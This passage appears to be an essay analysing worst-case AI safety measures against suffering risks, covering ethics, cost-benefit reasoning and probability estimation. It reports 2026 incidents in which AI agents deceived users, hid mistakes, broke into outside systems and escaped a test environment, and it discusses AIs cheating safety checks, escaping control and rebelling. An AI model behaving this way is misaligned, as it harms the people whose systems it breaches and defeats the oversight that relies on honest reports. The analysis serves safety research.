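The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* goes further, concluding from the same research that the public's views on average favour giving priority to preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. This seems too strong. If suffering counts one and a half times as much as happiness, or even three times, the benefit of preventing it rises by the same factor. That would rarely decide whether to prioritise prevention when the estimated probability of such futures could be wrong by a factor of ten. NICE already uses weights of this size, multiplying the benefit of treating the most severe conditions by up to 1.7. An advocate of worst-case measures therefore loses little by giving suffering no extra weight.

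Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument from plausible-looking principles for the much stronger claim that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering of a certain depth. Anyone who accepts this claim and also maximises expected value is committed to fanaticism, because no certain gain in happiness could outweigh even the smallest chance of such suffering. A case for worst-case AI safety measures that is meant to avoid fanaticism therefore can't use this claim as a premise, even for an audience that finds it convincing.

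### What the creator of a risk owes

A well-known legal formula for the duty to take precautions comes from the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

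Judge Learned Hand reasoned that whether the barge's owner was negligent depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and barges were constantly being moved, so the danger was considerable. Keeping someone aboard during working hours was a small burden, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

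As a made-up example, suppose an AI developer could add a safeguard for $2 million. Without it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that would do $5 billion of harm, so P × L is $5 million. If the safeguard would prevent only half of such failures, its cost should be compared with the expected loss it prevents, which is $2.5 million. The developer would still be obliged to add the safeguard at $2 million, but not at $3 million. A second safeguard that halved the remaining risk would be worth only $1.25 million.

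This premise suits worst-case measures because it is familiar and applies to the party with the best chance of making a difference. The law supports it less than the formula suggests. Courts seldom put numbers into the formula, and negligence claims generally come from identifiable victims after the harm. Minds that do not exist yet can't sue, and a developer that caused a large enough catastrophe could never pay the damages. The argument therefore has to rest on the rule as a moral principle that the law partly reflects.

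The formula is also an expected-value calculation, so anyone using it to defend a safety measure still has to apply the cut-off and the harm cap.

### The argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments make similar comparisons when they regulate. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They want to replace a common argument from longtermism, the view that how humanity's long-term future goes is particularly important. On that argument, extinction is terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of happy future lives. They object that many people reject this premise, and that it would commit governments to extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

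Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combining these gives a risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. They propose a package that includes vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They project that it would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

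Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting this at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. Even if only Americans alive today count, the benefit is about $517 billion. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

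The main objection is that the result depends on a reduction in risk that nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This clarifies the claim but gives little evidence for it. A sceptic who thinks the figure is closer to 1 in 2,000 would calculate a benefit of $323 billion, less than the cost.

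The argument is stronger for pandemics. One as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. AI catastrophes have no such historical record, but AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. By the same method, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. This is a much less demanding assumption, and the figure is still well above a cut-off of one in a million.

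Shulman and Thornley count deaths, but a fail-safe measure might reduce suffering without saving any lives. Health economists' quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) offer a way to include suffering. One QALY is a year in perfect health, so a person who dies ten healthy years early loses ten QALYs. A person who spends those years in the worst state on the new UK scale, valued at −0.567, loses 10 × (1 + 0.567) = 15.67 QALYs, so ten years in that state count as about 1.6 times as bad as losing them. The interview method cannot record values below −1, so no state can count as more than twice as bad as losing the same years. This harm cap for each person probably understates how bad torture is, but it also prevents a single horrifying description from dominating the estimate.

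Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it justified a regulation against prison rape using an estimate of how much Americans would pay to prevent rape. An average of $5 a year from each American would total $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley have in mind refuges that would help humanity recover from a catastrophe, but the same reasoning could justify funding measures against extreme suffering, if people wanted them.

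### What four moral theories make of a small risk

Cost-benefit analysis resembles utilitarianism, so a cost-benefit case for precautions doesn't show that they are justified under other moral views. Even utilitarians disagree about how important worst-case measures are.

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023) points out that this makes the absence of sentient life tragic, because of all the happiness there could have been. Suppose a good future is worth 100 units, an empty one 0 and a terrible one −100. A fail-safe measure that turned the terrible future into an empty one would gain 100 units, while alignment work that turned it into a good one would gain 200. A classical utilitarian will pay for a cheap fail-safe measure, but will put alignment first unless the fail-safe measure is at least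 twice as likely to work for the same money.

People with suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering, and the strictest count nothing else. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the terrible future is worth −300 units, so the fail-safe measure gains 300 and alignment gains 400. If only suffering counts, and the good future contains none, the fail-safe measure and alignment are equally valuable, and the choice depends on which is easier. All of these people want to reduce a small risk of extreme suffering, but they disagree about how much of a limited budget should go to it.

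Duty-based views, such as Kant's, hold that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they would do more good overall. On these views, a developer who exposes others to a risk of extreme suffering needs a justification that a bystander does not, since the duty not to harm people is usually stricter than the duty to help them. This strengthens the case for developers to take precautions and weakens the case for donors to fund them. A ban on every risk of serious harm would rule out driving, so most duty-based views have to allow risks that people take with due care. But some risks may be unacceptable even with precautions, particularly if the people exposed never agreed to them. A strict Kantian might therefore say that the developer should not build the system at all, even with added safeguards.

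Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon, who developed this view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them together. In his best-known example, a worker is receiving agonising electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and an immediate rescue would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue the worker however many people are watching. The severity of a harm therefore matters a great deal to contractualists, but the number of people affected matters much less to them than to utilitarians.

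Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the torture of a million people, chosen at random from the world's eight billion. Each person's chance of being a victim is 1 in 8 million. Some contractualists discount each person's objection by this chance, and might then find even a modest precaution too expensive. Others consider the objection that an actual victim would have, which easily outweighs a developer's costs. But this second approach also seems to forbid air travel, since flying will almost certainly kill somebody. If the failure would harm everyone, each person's chance is 1 in 1,000, and both approaches support a reasonable precaution.

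Gloor claims that fail-safe measures can win broad agreement. This seems right for inexpensive precautions by the companies that create the risk, but doubtful for large budgets that would otherwise go to alignment or to helping people now. Someone who thinks nobody should build the system at all also may not want to endorse a safeguard for it.

### Whose suffering counts

The hypothetical $2 million safeguard also shows how much depends on who counts morally. The $5 billion of harm in that example falls on people now alive. Suppose the failure would also do $20 billion of harm to people not yet born and create digital minds (minds that run on computers). Assume there is a 10% chance that digital minds can suffer, and that if they can, their suffering would be as bad as $1 trillion of harm. The safeguard still prevents half of the failures.

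| Who counts | Expected harm if the failure happens | Value of the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People now alive | $5 billion | $2.5 million |
| People now alive and future people | $25 billion | $12.5 million |
| All of these and digital minds | $125 billion | $62.5 million |

The safeguard is worth buying at $2 million on any of these views. At $10 million, it would be worth buying only if future people or digital minds count morally, and at $50 million, only if digital minds do.

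If only people now alive count, s-risks themselves provide almost no reason for a safety measure, because nearly all of the victims would have to be future people or other minds. Eight billion people could hardly suffer on the scale of an s-risk unless somebody kept them alive for an extraordinarily long time. A person who cares only about the present generation can still support a worst-case measure if it is worthwhile for preventing smaller failures that would hurt people alive today.

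Counting the suffering of future people is less controversial than counting their happiness. Many philosophers think that the happiness a person would have is no moral reason to create them, but nearly all of these philosophers agree that it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable. Most of the public seems to accept both a reason to create happy people and a reason not to create miserable ones. Caviola and colleagues describe a study by the economist Dean Spears that asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought it relevant both whether the child's life would be full of happiness and whether it would be full of suffering, while only 15% thought that suffering alone was relevant. The case for preventing miserable future lives can therefore appeal even to people who think extinction would be bad only because those already living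 would die.

Digital minds are the most contested part. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) distinguish the view that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of from the view that only living things can be conscious. On stricter versions of the second view, no AI system can suffer, however it behaves. Fernandez and colleagues think the worst possibility is that people wrongly deny that AI systems are conscious, because they could then cause suffering on an unprecedented scale without noticing. They also warn that wrongly attributing consciousness to AI systems could lead society to neglect humans and animals that do have interests.

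Forecasts about digital minds cannot resolve this disagreement, because two people could agree on how many there will be and still disagree about whether any of them can suffer. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that they can suffer can include them in the illustration without relying on tiny probabilities, since the chance that the failure happens and the minds suffer is 1 in 10,000. For someone who puts the chance that they can suffer at 1 in 10,000, the combined probability is 1 in 10 million, so a rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million would exclude digital minds, however many there are. An advocate can avoid the dispute by first making a case that counts only humans, then adding digital minds separately for those who think they might count.

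## Estimating how likely the outcomes are

Someone who has settled whose suffering counts still needs to know how likely that suffering is, but there are few published figures. Writers also use "s-risk" for quite different outcomes, which makes their judgements hard to compare.

Severe suffering for a hundred million people over several years would be much too small to be an s-risk, but it would still rank among the worst disasters that governments plan for. "Mass suffering" here means suffering on at least that scale. Any s-risk outcome would also be mass suffering, so mass suffering is at least as likely as an s-risk, and probably considerably more likely.

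Mass suffering also has precedents, including wars and slavery. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* suggests that factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Meat producers killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020 and have killed at least 10 billion every year since 1970. An advocate who wants to avoid relying on tiny probabilities can argue from mass suffering alone, and offer astronomical outcomes as an extra reason to people who find them credible.

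### Published estimates

Most published judgements compare s-risks with human extinction and give no probability for either. In *S-risks*, a talk for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel (2017) argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The same organisation says in its 2023 guide that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. These statements leave very different impressions, but they are compatible because the guide refers only to the worst cases.

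*S-risks*, a 2022 profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, shows that the likelihood of s-risks depends heavily on how they are defined. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far, especially if many more individuals exist. But it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself. A huge and mostly happy civilisation could contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen without being worse than extinction.

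None of these sources gives a probability, and the Center for Reducing Suffering says that nobody can calculate a precise one. In a 2017 forum discussion, an AI safety researcher guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential catastrophes in general. Applying that ratio to Ord's 10% estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI gives about 1 in 1,000, but this only combines two people's intuitions. There seems to be no published estimate for mass suffering caused by AI.

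The Center on Long-Term Risk gives two reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal is to cause suffering, but thinks deliberate cruelty is only a tiny part of the danger. Early sentient AI systems might be unable to communicate, so their makers could hurt them without noticing. An AI whose goal is just to make paperclips might run worker programs that learn through something like pain. Agents competing for resources might also harm each other, even if they all dislike suffering.

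Daniel warns that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can recall an example, which leads them to underestimate events that have never happened. The same habit can also lead to overestimates. Daniel's talk opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a digital copy of a woman endures months of solitary confinement while her captor waits a few seconds. The audience may then overestimate the probability of such outcomes because the story makes them easy to imagine.

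Daniel concludes that anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks bears the burden of proof, because s-risks require only technology that AI-risk researchers already expect. This seems too strong. For a misaligned AI to cause an s-risk, there must also be enormous numbers of minds that can suffer and something that keeps them suffering. Each extra condition lowers the probability. S-risks could also happen without misalignment, for example if people in full control of AI systems mistreated digital minds. This possibility raises the probability of s-risks, but not obviously by enough to make up the difference.

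### Multiplying the steps

One way to estimate the probability of an outcome is to break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The table applies this method to mass suffering caused by an AI system that escapes human control, using invented numbers for an advocate of worst-case measures and a sceptic.

| Step | Advocate | Sceptic |
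| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies build AI systems that can control resources on a very large scale | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People lose control of at least one such system | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The system causes severe suffering, beyond deaths or economic damage | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The suffering reaches very many beings before anyone can stop it | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All four | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

The advocate's estimate is 1 in 1,000 and the sceptic's is 1 in 100,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, even though they never differ by more than a factor of five on any single step. Writing out the steps at least lets them see which ones they disagree on.

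This method often gives answers that are too low. If someone divides a process into ten steps and gives each a cautious-sounding 50%, the product is about 1 in 1,000, whatever the process is. People also forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. An AI system capable of escaping control would probably be good at resisting attempts to stop it, so the last step is more likely after an escape than it would seem on its own. If the advocate raised the probability of that step from 0.2 to 0.5, the result would be 1 in 400.

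When the estimated risk is very small, the chance that the analysis is wrong may matter more than the estimate. *Thinking long-term, vast and slow* raises this problem about a study of risks from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If the sceptic is 95% confident in the chain of steps, and thinks the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the chain were badly wrong, the overall estimate should be about 1 in 17,000, and most of it comes from the possibility of error. A mistake in the other direction would matter much less, since a 5% chance that the true risk is zero lowers the estimate by only 5%. An advocate could abuse this reasoning by assuming an enormous risk whenever the sceptic is wrong, so the figure for that case needs its own justification.

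### Adding up the pathways

A single chain also leaves out every other way of reaching the same outcome. The Center for Reducing Suffering therefore points to many separate pathways, all of which humanity would have to avoid. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, factory farming could still spread through space and a totalitarian regime could still become permanent. If ten independent pathways each have a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%.

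The arithmetic is right, but ten pathways can make the total at most ten times the probability of the most likely one. If each had a probability of one in a billion, the total would be only 1 in 100 million. The argument therefore also needs evidence that the individual probabilities aren't tiny. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that cruelty and indifference have caused great suffering throughout history, that technology keeps creating new ways to cause it, and that future populations could be far larger. These are good reasons to take mass suffering seriously, but they are weaker evidence for astronomical suffering because they don't show that the practices that cause suffering would survive while civilisation expanded enormously.

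Pathways that share a cause have a lower combined probability than independent ones, though often not much lower. Suppose all ten need digital minds that can suffer, there is a 10% chance of such minds, and each pathway then has an independent 1% chance. Each pathway has an overall probability of 0.1%, and the chance that at least one occurs is about 0.96%. At the other extreme, if there were a 0.1% chance of such minds and every pathway were certain to follow, the combined probability would be only 0.1%.

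Shared errors are a bigger worry than shared causes. One person usually guesses all ten probabilities, and if that person overestimates each one tenfold, the total will be roughly ten times too high. Lists are also easy to pad, and the ten pathways may turn out to be only three, described in different ways.

When choosing a safety measure, the probability of the pathway it blocks is usually more relevant than the total. A safeguard against inverted objectives does nothing about factory farming in space, so the case for it has to use the illustration's 0.1% for that pathway, not the 1% total. The total is more useful for deciding whether to study s-risks at all.

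### Agents acting against instructions in 2026

There is now considerable evidence about the early steps of the chain. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR observed 18 of these in its own tests, took 24 from public documents and received two anonymously from companies. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In 25 cases, the agent exceeded its task and engaged in some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, but METR compiled these cases before more serious incidents came to light.

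In July 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later admitted that its models had escaped from a test environment (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). In September, OpenAI published the first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The models had hidden mistakes and broken rules (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*). Four more reports in October involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents critical but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

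These reports don't give a rate, because they leave out how many tasks the agents carried out without trouble. They are also incomplete. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language coding wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, but the company chose not to disclose this because it considered the case similar to others it had shared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* recounts that the company then said it was past time to define standards for reporting such incidents. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe cases.

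The incidents make the second step of the chain easier to believe, because agents already exceed their instructions and get past the barriers around them. OpenAI took months to discover some of the incidents, which also bears on the fourth step, since people can't stop a problem they haven't noticed. Even so, these incidents fall well short of a lasting loss of control over a system with vast resources.

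The incidents provide very little evidence about the third step. ITPro reported that OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on difficult or impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat. Breaking into a database to complete a task shows that an agent can overreach, but is no sign that it aims to cause suffering.

Suppose the sceptic responds by raising the probability of the second step from 0.1 to 0.5. The estimate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. Even certainty about the first two steps would raise it only to 1 in 1,000, because the sceptic still gives the last two steps a combined probability of 0.01 × 0.1. Evidence for those steps has to come from other sources, such as sign errors in real training runs or simulated wars between AI systems.

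### Forecasts about digital minds

The number of possible victims depends heavily on whether computers can host minds that suffer. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025. They asked about computer systems that have subjective experiences and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

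The median estimate was 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that somebody will eventually create one. The median was 20% for creation by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad also asked how fast digital minds would multiply if the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that within five years their combined capacity for welfare would match that of a billion humans. Some respondents expected much slower growth, and the average was 89 years even excluding those who answered "never".

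Caviola and Saad acknowledge that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably more likely to take part in their survey. The seven professional forecasters were much more doubtful than the rest, with a median of 15% for 2040, compared with about 50% among both the AI experts and the digital-minds researchers. But AI researchers in a larger and more representative survey also put the chance of AI systems with subjective experience by 2050 at 50%. A very cautious estimate could use the 0.1% chance of conscious AI by 2030 that the philosophers Sebo and Long defend as a lower bound, though they think the true chance is much higher.

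The forecasts are less informative about suffering. About 20% of those who answered expected the overall welfare of digital minds to be negative ten years after the first one appeared, while the median answer was slightly positive. Multiplying the 40% chance of digital minds by 2040 by this 20% would not give the chance of a terrible outcome, because the 20% is a share of respondents, who were not asked how probable they thought a negative outcome was. Overall welfare also does not show the extremes, since a negative balance could be mild and a positive one could include millions of minds in agony.

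Respondents who expected negative welfare worried about painful training, neglect by designers, and users who treat digital minds as tools. Those who expected positive welfare thought that designers might deliberately build in happiness, or that happier systems would be more productive and easier to sell. Most of these reasons concern the ordinary use of AI, so they matter more for incidental suffering than for the failures that fail-safe measures address.

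### Deciding when the estimate is a range

The advocate and the sceptic may never agree on whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but they can still agree about many measures. Suppose, for illustration, that mass suffering would do as much harm as a loss of $10 trillion, and that a measure would remove 10% of the expected harm. The measure is worth $1 billion on the advocate's estimate and $10 million on the sceptic's. Both should therefore support it if it costs $5 million and reject it if it costs $2 billion.

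For measures with costs in between, it helps to calculate the break-even probability of the outcome, which is the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent if the outcome were certain. For a measure that costs $100 million, this is 10⁸ ÷ (10¹³ × 0.1), or 1 in 10,000. People who can't name a probability may still be able to say whether the risk is above or below that.

Averaging the estimates is less neutral than it looks, because high estimates dominate the result. The ordinary average of the two is about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the advocate's estimate. This average is the correct figure for calculating expected harm if both estimates are equally credible, but a single wild guess can distort it. If a third person says 1 in 10 and receives just 1% of the weight, that guess adds 1 in 1,000, twice as much as the other two estimates together, and the argument then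 depends on the least plausible estimate.

An assessment can start from the lowest probability that an informed sceptic can defend step by step. If a measure is worthwhile at that probability, nobody has to settle the disagreement about how likely the outcome is. The estimate needs a step-by-step defence because somebody can always name a smaller number.

The lower end of the range, 1 in 100,000, also has to pass the test for tiny probabilities. If a measure prevented the outcome in 10% of cases, a developer responsible for the whole risk would have a 1 in a million chance of averting the outcome by using it, which is the cut-off. A measure that reliably made the outcome less bad would pass more easily.

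A government that always used the lowest estimate would reject many precautions that pay for themselves on average. If both estimates are equally credible, the $100 million measure has an expected benefit of about $505 million and is worth buying, though it would lose $90 million if the sceptic were right. Finding out in advance who is right would therefore be worth up to $45 million. According to 80,000 Hours, fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks, so more research may narrow the range of estimates fairly cheaply.

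None of these methods helps if nobody knows whether a measure does more good than harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this problem cluelessness, because the long-term effects of an action may depend on factors that people today can't foresee. Its main answer is to look for events in the near future that could fix conditions for a very long time, such as the arrival of the first AI able to stop anyone from changing its goals. A forecast then has to reach only as far as that event. The organisation also considers targeted measures generally less likely to backfire, because they affect a few factors that people can understand relatively easily. Anyone who uses a range for the probability of the outcome should therefore also use one for the effect of the measure. If the second range includes negative values, a higher probability of the outcome also increases the possible damage from the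 measure.

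## Limiting the damage when alignment partly fails

A fail-safe measure matters only if an attempt to align an AI fails, so its value depends on the kind of failure. Gloor sorted bad outcomes by how much control the developers have. They may control the AI fully but give it bad goals, almost succeed in giving it good ones, or have no control over its goals.

### Bad goals, near misses and uncontrolled AI

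An AI under full control can still cause suffering if its developers have bad or careless intentions. The AI might ignore the suffering of minds unlike ours, or it might serve people who want to punish their enemies. In another of Gloor's examples, the developers have the AI give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of the rulers enjoy cruelty. Fail-safe measures do little in these cases because the AI is working as intended. Gloor suggests spreading concern for all minds that can suffer and supporting the AI projects with the best values.

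In a near miss, the AI is almost aligned, but the remaining error makes the outcome very bad. Suppose its goal describes humanlike beings and the conditions meant to make them happy. A programming mistake or loophole could change those conditions so that they make the beings miserable, and the AI might then fill as much of the universe as it could with miserable beings. A near miss can involve more suffering than a complete failure because an AI with a botched version of human values still has a reason to create minds.

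An uncontrolled AI has goals that nobody intended, which probably have nothing to do with minds that can suffer. Any suffering it caused would be a by-product of the worker programs and simulations it uses, or of war with other AIs. Gloor suggests that AIs with modest goals may cause more suffering than AIs with ambitious ones. An AI that maximizes paperclips has a reason to run few simulations, because they use resources that could go into making paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip doesn't face this tradeoff. It could devote whole galaxies to simulating possible threats to the paperclip, and some of the simulated minds might suffer.

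### Gloor's proposals

Gloor wants safety researchers to first solve the problems that could cause the worst near misses, so that later progress is unlikely to end in one. They would compare methods of giving an AI its values by how bad the result would be if each method failed at its weakest point. For example, they would ask whether it is safer to write out a goal explicitly or to have the AI work out what people would want after careful reflection.

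The method whose failures do the least harm may not be the one most likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ambitious method succeeds 80% of the time and 10% of its failures are terrible, while a cautious method succeeds 70% of the time and only 1% of its failures are terrible. The cautious method reduces the chance of a terrible outcome from 2% to 0.3%, but it also lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The comparison is also less reliable if there are kinds of failure that researchers haven't thought of.

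Backup goals would limit the damage after a mistake. Developers would give the AI a main goal, a set of safety criteria, and a simpler goal that takes over if the main one doesn't meet the criteria. Gloor saw two difficulties. People with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and the switch would have to happen in the right circumstances. The switch is especially hard to get right when the main goal is almost correct, because such a goal will pass most checks. A capable AI would also have a reason to cheat on the checks, since the switch would replace its goal.

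The proposal also fits today's systems poorly. A language model acquires any goals it has through training, so it has no separate goal component that developers could swap for another. The nearest equivalent may be a monitor that hands a task to a more limited model when it detects a problem, but this only works while people still control which model is running.

Gloor's third idea, which he called dummy goals, is for researchers who don't expect their AI to become dangerous. They would give their experimental AI a goal that is easy to program, poses interesting problems, and would lead to a decent outcome if the AI became extremely powerful. This would take little effort if such a goal exists. But companies now train their most capable models on real work such as programming, and are unlikely to replace it with a harmless exercise. The projects most likely to lose control of an AI may also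 be the least interested in this precaution.

Gloor's argument about the paperclip protector creates a problem for both backup goals and dummy goals. Making a goal modest isn't enough to make it safe, because a very powerful AI with a modest goal would have resources to spare for simulations. A good backup goal would therefore need some aversion to causing suffering or to using resources at all, which makes it less simple.

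### Making AIs less spiteful

Later proposals are less ambitious and don't try to give an AI a complete replacement goal. They aim for one disposition that would limit the harm it does, whatever else it ends up wanting. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, focuses on reducing spite, an intrinsic preference for frustrating the preferences of others. Spite can be general, or directed only at a particular group or at those who have wronged the agent. An agent that punishes others purely to deter them isn't spiteful, because it would stop if punishment no longer deterred them.

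Spite could make a future with advanced AI worse in two ways. A spiteful AI may value another's suffering for its own sake. It also has less reason to settle a destructive conflict, because it counts the damage to its opponent as a benefit. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent will generally try to keep the ones it has, so an early reduction in spite might last.

They describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

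- Spite can work as a commitment. If others believe that an agent will fight even at great cost to itself, they may give in to its demands, and training then rewards the preference that makes the threat believable.
- Harming others can directly improve an agent's score. This happens when developers select whichever agent does best relative to the rest.
- An AI that learns from people may copy their spite, for example by imitating someone who retaliates even when it does them no good.
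- Spite can also arise because a model generalises badly from something harmless or useful. Human vengefulness may have begun as deterrence, but people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

Relative scoring, for example, can reward sabotage. Suppose an agent has 10 points and its rival has 11. The agent can win by raising its own score to 12 or by cutting the rival's score to 5. Both strategies work equally well if developers keep whichever agent comes first, but sabotage gains the agent nothing if they reward each agent only for its own points.

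To discourage spite, Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents on absolute performance, rewarding them for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. Developers could also filter spiteful examples out of the human data, tell the people who provide demonstrations what to avoid, and search for situations that provoke spite so that they can penalise it.

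Spite is hard to tell apart from justified punishment. Agents that never punish anyone are easy to exploit, so developers need a test that separates an agent enforcing a rule from one that values the harm itself. Ordinary training may not reveal the difference. If every agent threatens to punish the slightest betrayal forever, no agent betrays another, so none has to carry out the threat. Training then never penalises the excessive punishment, which may appear for the first time after release.

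Reducing spite could also backfire if it made an aligned AI seem easier to exploit and led others to offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already settled on their strategies. They also expect the measure to matter mostly for misaligned AIs, whose weakness in bargaining is less of a loss. Overall, they consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

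There is little experimental evidence on whether these changes would work. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in its review of 2025 that it had tested whether training on games with a fixed total to divide makes models spiteful, but it had not yet published the results. The closest published experiment seems to be *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026), on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The researchers first studied these traits in 318 people and found that inappropriate emotional responses, such as joy at another's pain, were the main link between them. They then trained leading language models on items from personality questionnaires. Training on as few as 36 items shifted the models' behaviour on other tests, making it closely resemble that of antisocial people.

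This is decent evidence that a small amount of training can bring out a nasty character, which gives developers a reason to check their data. It is much weaker evidence for the proposed remedy. Lulla and colleagues added antisocial material on purpose, whereas Macé and colleagues want to remove subtle pressures from training and hope this changes the model's final goals. If 36 items can make a model antisocial, a little careless training later could also undo the improvement.

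### Making AIs avoid large gambles

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research organisation Forethought suggests paying misaligned AIs to cooperate, since an AI that gets nothing from cooperating has little to lose by rebelling. Payment wouldn't work if the AI simply maximised its expected resources. With a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would refuse any offer of less than half the universe. Forethought therefore proposes that developers try to make AIs risk-averse, so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the one before.

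A simple version gives the AI a utility of 1 − e^(−x) for x units of resources. A guaranteed 1 unit has a utility of about 0.63. A gamble with an even chance of 1,000 units or nothing has an expected utility of about 0.50, so the AI takes the guaranteed unit. A larger prize wouldn't change this, because utility never rises above 1 and the gamble's expected utility therefore never rises above 0.50. An AI like this isn't fanatical about gains, since a sufficiently unlikely prize can't outweigh a decent guaranteed amount, however large the prize is.

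In Forethought's main example, the AI's utility from x dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01x). The AI sees a 51% chance that people will pay what they offer and a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed. It cooperates if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.50, which requires an offer of about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, this is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day. The company could easily pay a hundred times as much, in case it has misjudged the AI's preferences.

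The number that multiplies x, 0.01 here, determines how risk-averse the AI is, and developers have a lot of room for error in setting it. At 0.000001, the necessary offer rises to $3.94 million, which developers might still be able to afford for a very capable AI. But too much risk aversion can make the AI prefer a small, likely theft to cooperating. Suppose it could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. It would cooperate at 0.01 but prefer to steal at anything above about 0.07.

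A deal with a misaligned AI works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI that is almost certain it could take over will do so whatever anyone offers. Forethought hopes that deals with earlier, weaker AIs, such as paying one to reveal that it is misaligned, would help people align later ones.

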